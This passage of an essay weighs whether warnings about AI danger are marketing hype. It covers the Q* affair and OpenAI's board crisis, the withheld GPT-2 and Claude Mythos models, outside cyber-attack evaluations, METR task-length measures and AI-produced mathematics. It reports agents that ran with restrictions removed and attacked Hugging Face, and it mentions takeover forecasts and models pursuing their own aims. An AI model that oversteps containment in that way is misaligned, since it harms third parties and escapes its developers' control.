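The promotion and the warning came from different people, though. Altman's public remark at the summit made OpenAI sound exciting but contained no warning. The warning was in the letter, if it existed, and sending that privately to the board would have been a poor way to reach customers. Reporters put the two together. An employee may have leaked the story to make the company look powerful, but we don't know who the sources were or what they wanted, and the company declined to confirm it. The coverage exaggerated and may well have promoted OpenAI, so it fits the hype reading reasonably well, but it is weak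 evidence about the motives of whoever wrote the letter.

Karen Hao, writing in The Atlantic, was more concerned that nobody outside OpenAI could check how important Q* was. Two people who knew the project confirmed to her that OpenAI had been applying the algorithm to mathematics, but they doubted that it was a big enough breakthrough to inspire dread. She observed that researchers take a long time to agree on whether something was a breakthrough. Companies make this harder by keeping their work secret. According to Best of AI's summary of her article, OpenAI justified its secrecy partly as a way to avoid speeding up the path to superintelligence, and admitted that it also protected the company's competitive advantage.

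This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because outsiders cannot tell a company that hides a dangerous discovery for safety from one that hides a dull discovery to seem impressive.

### Why the board acted

The directors' explanations give the danger story almost no support. When Helen Toner resigned from the board, she wrote that its decision was about its ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI released only the summary, and by then it had good reason to want the matter closed.

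Toner gave more detail on a podcast that May. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Other accounts are similar. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article drawn from a later book by Hao, in which Sutskever tells three directors that Altman is the wrong person to have a "finger on the button for AGI". The directors already knew that the rules of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models before release, had been broken. According to Harrison Dupré, Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had once falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip that kind of review.

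In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, an ally of Altman's, attributed the crisis to "interpersonal tensions" and said it was mostly "not the more interesting technological things". Q* may have contributed through a petty grievance. People familiar with the matter told reporters that Sutskever had been upset when Altman promoted Pachocki, one of the two researchers credited with Q*, to director of research.

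None of these explanations involves a discovery that threatened humanity. The claim that such a discovery led to Altman's dismissal still rests on two anonymous sources, whom better-placed people have contradicted. Nobody has produced evidence that the Q* of 2023 could have harmed anyone, and a program that solves school mathematics is unlikely to be dangerous.

Fear about AI's future did play a part, however. Sutskever's remark makes sense only if he expected somebody to have a finger on that button one day. The directors' complaints about safety reviews concerned safety as well as Altman's honesty. Q* was not a menace, but some people at OpenAI took the danger of AI seriously enough to risk the company over who should run it, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole affair as marketing.

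### From Q* to o1

The technical story held up much better. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a project named Strawberry, which was formerly called Q*, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). Strawberry was meant to plan ahead and solve problems that take several steps. That September OpenAI released it as o1 (Metz, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, 2024), the company's first reasoning model.

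Evidence beyond Reuters' sources also links Q* to o1. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), the page for an interview with the researcher Jerry Tworek, describes him as having worked on Q* "before it was Strawberry before it was o1". OpenAI's list of o1 contributors names Tworek, Pachocki and Sidor among the leaders, and Sutskever and Brown among the foundational contributors. It also includes Karl Cobbe and Hunter Lightman, who were lead authors on the two OpenAI papers about verifiers that Lee had used as clues.

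Lee and LeCun had guessed roughly the right kind of method. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as the most general combination so far of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. The model could backtrack when a line of thought failed, and it was better at mathematics than at writing essays. But its abilities carried over to other subjects far better than those of the Rubik's cube hand. On science questions too hard for non-experts with half an hour of internet access, o1 answered about 70% correctly, close to the score of people with doctorates in the field.

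The advance was therefore real, and larger than most of the sceptics expected. They had good reasons to distrust the story about the letter, but those reasons had little bearing on whether the method worked, since an anonymous source can be wrong about events in a boardroom and still be right about the research. Marcus's argument from past failures was relevant to the method, and a person might reasonably have used it to give Q* a low chance of success, but Q* turned out to be one of the exceptions he had allowed for.

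In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, describes what may be the same research. In mid-2023, he recalls, a project called "RLSlow" produced the first results that made his team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and "Szymon", presumably Sidor, spent that night at the office. He writes that they were trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert others, rather than thinking about products.

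He doesn't mention Q*, a letter or the board. He is also writing three years later, on the website of a company that sells AI, in an essay that praises its newest model. But if the account is accurate, the work alarmed two of the people closest to it months before any reporter heard of it. They were afraid of where the method would lead. That fear is more reasonable than the one in the headlines, and a reporter could easily turn it into the claim that the discovery itself "could threaten humanity".

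People with access to the research also disagreed about how important it was. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview, Brown recalls someone who left OpenAI for a competitor after OpenAI had discovered its reasoning method but before it announced o1. That person later told him they hadn't thought the Strawberry models were such a big deal and had believed their colleagues were making too much of them.

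## Companies that call their own models too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but both companies refused to release their models in the usual way because of the harm people might do with them. These cases fit the hype reading better than anything the professors signed in 2023, because each company was warning about its own product rather than a machine someone might build later.

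OpenAI was worried about GPT-2 being used for fake text, and Anthropic about Claude Mythos being used for hacking. Neither company was warning of extinction. The two cases are therefore some evidence about whether AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their own models, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening for a page or more. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published samples and a much smaller version but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company did this because people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse.

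OpenAI hedged a good deal when it announced GPT-2. It wrote that users needed a few tries to get a good sample, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. It called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and noted that other researchers could build a copy. Neither this announcement nor Anthropic's announcement of Mythos seven years later contains the phrase "too dangerous", though reporters have used it to describe both models.

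According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers considered OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it hindered research on countermeasures more than copying, because such models are the best tools for recognising their own output.

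In May 2019 OpenAI began a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions. It released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners had found that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell study, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk.

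OpenAI found nobody using GPT-2 for the harms it had listed, even though smaller versions and outside copies had been available for months. This doesn't prove that the original worry was baseless, because OpenAI had kept the full model back during that period and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. OpenAI was right about what the model could do but, as far as anyone could tell in 2019, overestimated how much people would misuse it.

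OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell, so any profit from the publicity would have been indirect. MIT Technology Review wrote that the model had "catapulted" the lab into the public eye, and OpenAI ended both its February and November posts by mentioning that it was hiring. But Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave the magazine another explanation. He said that people building AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them.

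On that account, GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. It makes sense to rehearse with a fairly harmless model, but the public may mistake the rehearsal for a real warning and be slower to believe the next one. Clark and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the February post, later helped found Anthropic.

### The Mythos announcement

In March 2026 a data leak revealed that Anthropic had a new and more powerful model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic announced the model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been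 in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, for 27 years.

Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It said it wanted ordinary users to have models of this class eventually, once it had built safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

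Anthropic's other claims about Mythos Preview were less alarming than the headlines. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and faults, rates the overall risk of catastrophe from the model as low, and the risk from the model pursuing aims of its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A footnote adds that Anthropic's safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. The footnote can support either a critic's view that the restriction was for show or a supporter's view that the company was doing more than it had promised, so it doesn't help much to decide between them.

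Outsiders could check some of the claims immediately, because the software's developers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. For many other claims, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the same text in April. But nobody can tell from the hash how much human help the model had in finding the flaw.

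### The charge of advertising

Three days after the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) argued that system cards imitate the list of side effects in a drug commercial, although AI companies publish them voluntarily. The essay suggests that a company might make its product sound scary because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is a story in GPT-4's system card from which OpenAI omitted people's prompts and interventions. The complaint is serious because a reader who doesn't know about this help will overestimate the model.

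Some security experts were sceptical too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Bruce Schneier, who had regretted signing the extinction statement, called the whole thing a marketing stunt. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or tell what role people had played. Marcus thought Mythos probably wasn't AGI, but that this was a distraction because AI can cause harm without being AGI.

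Some people who take AI catastrophe seriously also had doubts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had made an explainer about Mythos that some viewers found alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he defended the explainer but put himself at "50/50" on the title question.

Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her remark was about AI companies in general. Testers can check whether the claims about Mythos are unsubstantiated, and some had already done so.

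### Newport on "doom trolling"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist rather than an ethics scholar, reached a similar conclusion. He thinks generative AI can produce very useful and perhaps revolutionary products. His June 2026 essay on "doom trolling" responded to *When AI builds itself*, a report in which Anthropic discussed AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Newport wanted AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer companies by explaining what their products are good for, justifying the costs and affirming that they don't intend to cause existential damage.

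As with Q*, news reports made Anthropic's report sound more dramatic than it was. Bode, who considered the coverage free marketing, noted that many outlets said Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. In the passage he quoted, Anthropic said only that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if there were an effective way to do it, and that doing so might leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

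Newport's advice does not fit Mythos well. If Ford found that its trucks might catch fire, we would want it to say so. Newport's imaginary Ford is outrageous because it keeps selling the trucks, whereas Anthropic held Mythos back when it gave its warning in April. A consumer company that discovered its software could break into other people's computers, and then talked only about benefits, would deserve more criticism than Anthropic got.

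In September, several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning that the work could kill billions of people. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He called the idea that models will work out the missing steps themselves a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

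But Newport now thought the belief itself was causing harm. He cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's hacking experiments led to attacks on Hugging Face, the AI company. By his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions from its agents and run them in poorly contained environments because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He acknowledged that a possible share offering might have added to the pressure, but the more he talked to people connected to the companies, the more he believed that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drove much of their irresponsible behaviour.

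Newport also wrote that people should expect "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from these labs. Anthropic had given a similar warning in April, so he and the company disagreed less about Mythos than his tone suggests.

### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

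The harder kind of test simulates a whole attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

No one was defending the simulated company, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports Anthropic's claim of a real advance but leaves open how much damage the model could have done to a well-defended bank.

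In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. Anthropic had described the two as a single leap. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test results into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

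The 90% confidence interval for the seven-month estimate is wide, from 3 to 13 months. Some of the results came from Anthropic, including those from one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump. But the institute's tests contributed too, and Epoch AI thought the advance in exploitation was clear.

A month earlier, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported that a version of GPT-5.5 built for security work performed about as well as Mythos in outside testing. Epoch AI attributed much of the confusion to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. The stronger version later completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it, and Mythos Preview had failed to do so in the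 institute's first report. Several older tests had also become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free use. More searching would turn up more vulnerabilities even with an ordinary model, so we can't conclude from the increase that Mythos is better at finding them.

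Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a rough test of this. Its developers had reportedly searched the code with several AI tools before Mythos arrived. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One heavily inspected program isn't representative, and there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos as capable as elite security researchers, but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

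Epoch AI concluded that Mythos wasn't "just 'hype'", but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. The public evidence therefore supported Anthropic's April claim of a leap in exploiting flaws well, but the company's claim of a leap in finding them went somewhat beyond that evidence.

### From restriction to general sale

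On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate programs detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It released Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed, only to vetted organisations.

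Anthropic had described this plan in April, so the release wasn't a reversal. But a critic could point to the timing. Nolan reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering just over a week before the release. At about the same time, on 2 June, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need very robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop", but seven days later it called its safeguards robust enough.

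Such safeguards take more than a week to build and test. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat them. So either the 2 June post made a solution sound further away than it was, or the company declared the problem solved rather quickly. In a short trial, the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a general way around the safeguards.

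A frightening model may make a company look valuable to investors, but so does revenue, and Fable 5 cost customers twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If the share offering influenced Anthropic in June, it may well have pushed the company to stop withholding the model. Someone planning a publicity campaign might have withheld a model in spring and put an expensive one on sale by summer, but so might a company that honestly needed two months to build safeguards.

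Because it withheld Mythos, Anthropic couldn't sell its best model to the public between April and June, while paying for its partners to use it. The company may have given up less than this suggests, though. When it released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once there was enough computing capacity. If capacity was also short in April, Anthropic couldn't have served everyone anyway. Its partners, which included some of the world's richest companies, would also pay two and a half times the later price of Fable 5 once their free credits ran out.

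Tests can rule out the simplest version of the charge, in which a company invents a dangerous ability to impress customers, but further testing wouldn't show why the company announced the danger. The institute would count the same number of completed attack steps whether the executives who announced the model were frightened, greedy or both. To show that Anthropic withheld Mythos for publicity, a critic would need other evidence, such as internal messages about the announcement or a record of the company hiding a comparable danger when a warning would have hurt sales.

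Events after the release show that a reputation for dangerous products can hurt a company's business. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials learned of a report describing a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

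Anthropic now had a reason to play down what its model had done. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws the report showed Fable 5 finding, and that the report had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic said that weaker models could match Fable 5's findings only after losing nearly three weeks of sales.

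## Do the warnings depend on exaggerating what AI can do?

According to a review in Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna accuse doomers in *The AI Con* of adding to the hype by exaggerating AI's importance and value. Some warnings are about existing AI systems, while others are about what could happen if someone built a much more capable one. A critic needs different evidence to show that each kind of warning exaggerates.

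### Present claims and conditional claims

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute described the AI systems of March 2023 as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", a claim people could check against GPT-4. But the institute also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. That demand would have made just as much sense if GPT-4 had been less capable. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 doesn't depend on the abilities of current chatbots either. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, and more than 134,000 people have signed it.

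The extinction statement is conditional too, as is most safety research. The reasoning is roughly:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(someone builds a very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if they do)

Someone who puts the chance of building such an AI at 60%, and the chance of catastrophe if it is built at 20%, gets a risk of 12%. If they cut the 60% to 30% after a disappointing new model, the risk falls to 6%. The 20% doesn't change, because it isn't an estimate of how good today's models are.

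Several of the critics' best objections apply only to claims about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that exams are a poor guide to professional work weakened the letter's evidence about GPT-4, as did the complaint about "digital minds". Evidence that current agents are unreliable may be a reason to think a dangerous system is further off, but it is little help in predicting what such a system would do.

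Other objections would still apply even if AI companies kept all their promises. Richards and colleagues argued that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a capable system is not catastrophic unless it also gains power. These objections concern the 20% in the example, and improving test scores doesn't address them. The octopus argument applies to present and future systems, but only to those trained on text alone.

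The critics have a fair complaint about conditional warnings, which is that no product failure can count against a warning with no date. Anyone who wants governments to act this year has to give some idea of how soon the danger might arrive, and much of the evidence for that comes from what present systems can do. So people who give conditional warnings can't entirely avoid the argument about capabilities.

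### What the critics said models couldn't do

In 2023, Hanna and Bender denied that language models could reason and objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check what was in its models' training data. The second objection matters because a model trained on a question and its answer may just repeat the answer. Testers need problems whose answers can't have been in the training data to find out whether a model can reason.

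Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that the models couldn't do the work, so later results challenge their argument much less than Hanna and Bender's.

### Task lengths

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure that is easier to interpret than an exam score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "time horizon" as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. They then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

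P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, its success rate reaches 80% when tasks are a quarter as long as h.

The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By the beginning of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, an example used in AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

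That is nearly five doublings in 20 months. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter called AI systems nearly human-competitive at general tasks. Two years later, the best systems still failed half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. The letter's claim was an exaggeration when it was written if "general tasks" included tasks that take a person a morning, though it has since become a reasonable description of some kinds of work.

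A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. The tasks have answers that a tester can check. The longest estimates also come from new and harder tasks, so the 1-hour and 27-hour estimates are not on quite the same scale. When METR changed its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Errors of that size make any single figure doubtful, but they are far too small to explain a 27-fold increase.

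It is also unclear what a doubling means. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A small gain on a test could reflect a large gain in what a model can do, or the reverse. If so, the rise from 1 hour to 27 is good evidence that AI has improved, but it does little to show how much further AI must improve before it can do everything.

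People often use the chart to argue for more than this. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many people who share it imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The team behind the forecast *AI 2027* called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. He looked at the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. He also found that the gap had grown between June and October.

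This is the best recent evidence for the critics' charge of exaggeration. *AI 2027*, one of the best-known warnings of an AI takeover, predicted that models would by now do much longer pieces of real work than they can. But the comparison is stronger evidence against that forecast, and against treating METR's chart as a description of ordinary office work, than against METR's measurements. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, both of which are often missing from work inside a company.

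Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that their forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month after they made them. The trend up to 2025 had pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. We wouldn't expect such underestimates if people who worry about AI always exaggerated its progress.

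### New mathematics

An unsolved problem is a good test of whether a model can work something out, because there is no published answer for the model to memorize. But a problem that seems unsolved may have been solved in a forgotten paper. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. It also reports that in 2025 OpenAI claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when the answers had already been published. The mathematician who runs the list of problems called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Hanna and Bender's suspicion was justified in that case.

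It was a worse guide to what came next. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack by Claude Mythos on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a simplified version of the encryption standard AES. The cryptographer Green (2026) described both in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. Novaknown reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI had also translated some of the results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But about 38 of the 290 files did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper.

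In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, its failure rate or how it had trained the model. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". Hanna and Bender had earlier made a similar complaint about secrecy, but in this case outsiders could check the proofs even though they couldn't tell how OpenAI had produced them.

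The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thought that anyone who harped on this misunderstood how mathematics progresses, and he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by the next day the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library had "full confidence" in the proof. Alpöge first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this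 was a joke and that it was about 60,000.

A false debunking of the proof soon spread online. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, was more troubled by the many people who shared it than by the woman who wrote it. Their distrust of AI companies had evidently not made them careful about claims that played down what AI can do.

The proof answers the objection about training data as well as any result could. Nobody had a proof for Claude to copy, and anyone with enough computing power can check the one it helped to write. Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit than himself. The claim that language models can't reason is no longer tenable if reasoning has its ordinary sense of working out a new conclusion from what one already knows. One can still deny that Claude reasoned by defining reasoning to require understanding or consciousness.

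Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much larger conclusion from the proof. In remarks that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reproduced, he wrote that people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis as an early warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. He thought the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet suitable for weapons but shows that the production line works.

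His argument starts with a true claim about the present and moves to a conditional one. Its strength depends on whether improving AI is a task "you can definitely test". Parts of that work are, such as making a program run faster. Choosing which line of research to pursue is harder to test, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was right.

### Work without an answer key

METR gave models some tasks that call for this kind of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The results fit well with his and Narayanan's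 expectation that capabilities would keep rising while real work lagged behind.

The complaint about secrecy is also still partly valid. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could at least see the evidence and report its conclusions, which no outsider could do for GPT-4's training data in 2023. Everyone else has to trust METR, and METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

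### The critics' replies in 2026

Bender (2026) does not accept that AI is a single technology that can be measured. Her reference article from January, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, whose organisers needed a label that would tie together diverse research and appeal to a funder. She argues that the label still does this. It covers protein-folding programs, chess programs and chatbots, and so suggests that a single technology can do what all of them do.

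The warning against treating different AI systems as one technology is useful when a company promotes its products by citing someone else's protein research. It applies less well to the results of 2026, because Anthropic used models from the same Claude family both to attack HAWK and to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) responded to the summer's news in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*. They argued that when experts looked into the companies' claims, the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they had seemed and the hacking incidents mainly showed poor security. They thought words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue model" made the products look powerful while helping the companies escape responsibility for what they had done. They advised policymakers to rely on independent experts and ignore the companies' sense of urgency.

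Their essay came out two weeks before OpenAI's batch of papers and two months before the Riemann proof, so its verdict on mathematics is out of date. The later results meet the essay's own standard of independent expertise. Their point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and if anything it matters more when a company's agents can break into someone else's computers.

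MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn* (2026) argued that the hacking incidents behind that month's calls for a slowdown pointed to badly trained models rather than overly clever ones, and asked whether the executives wanted to limit the risk or their own embarrassment. But safety researchers mostly fear a model that is both clever enough to do damage and trained badly enough to do it. The incidents could embarrass the companies and still be small examples of that problem.

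Some of the most inflated claims about AI in 2026 came from optimists rather than from people issuing warnings. In August Sam Altman said that we were already in "the Singularity", and Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg wrote at length about "superhuman AI". Bender and Hanna criticized these texts in detail in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Optimists like these make claims about the present, which critics can check. METR's results on open-ended tasks are therefore stronger evidence against their claims than against the fears of people worried about a system that nobody has built.

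Gebru did not appear to have softened her view of the doom story by November. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduced an interview with her by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a massive marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Other critics of the industry had come to take the warnings more seriously. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation, a left-wing magazine, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

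### Understanding, takeover and sales

We don't yet know whether Claude understands the proof. Bender and Koller would ask whether it connects the symbols to anything outside them, and we can't answer that from 17.4 million lines of correct code. Alpöge wrote that he couldn't have produced anything readable, so possibly nobody understands the proof, but it is still correct. A system could likewise break into a bank's computers without understanding what a bank is, so the bank couldn't judge whether it was safe by settling whether the system understands.

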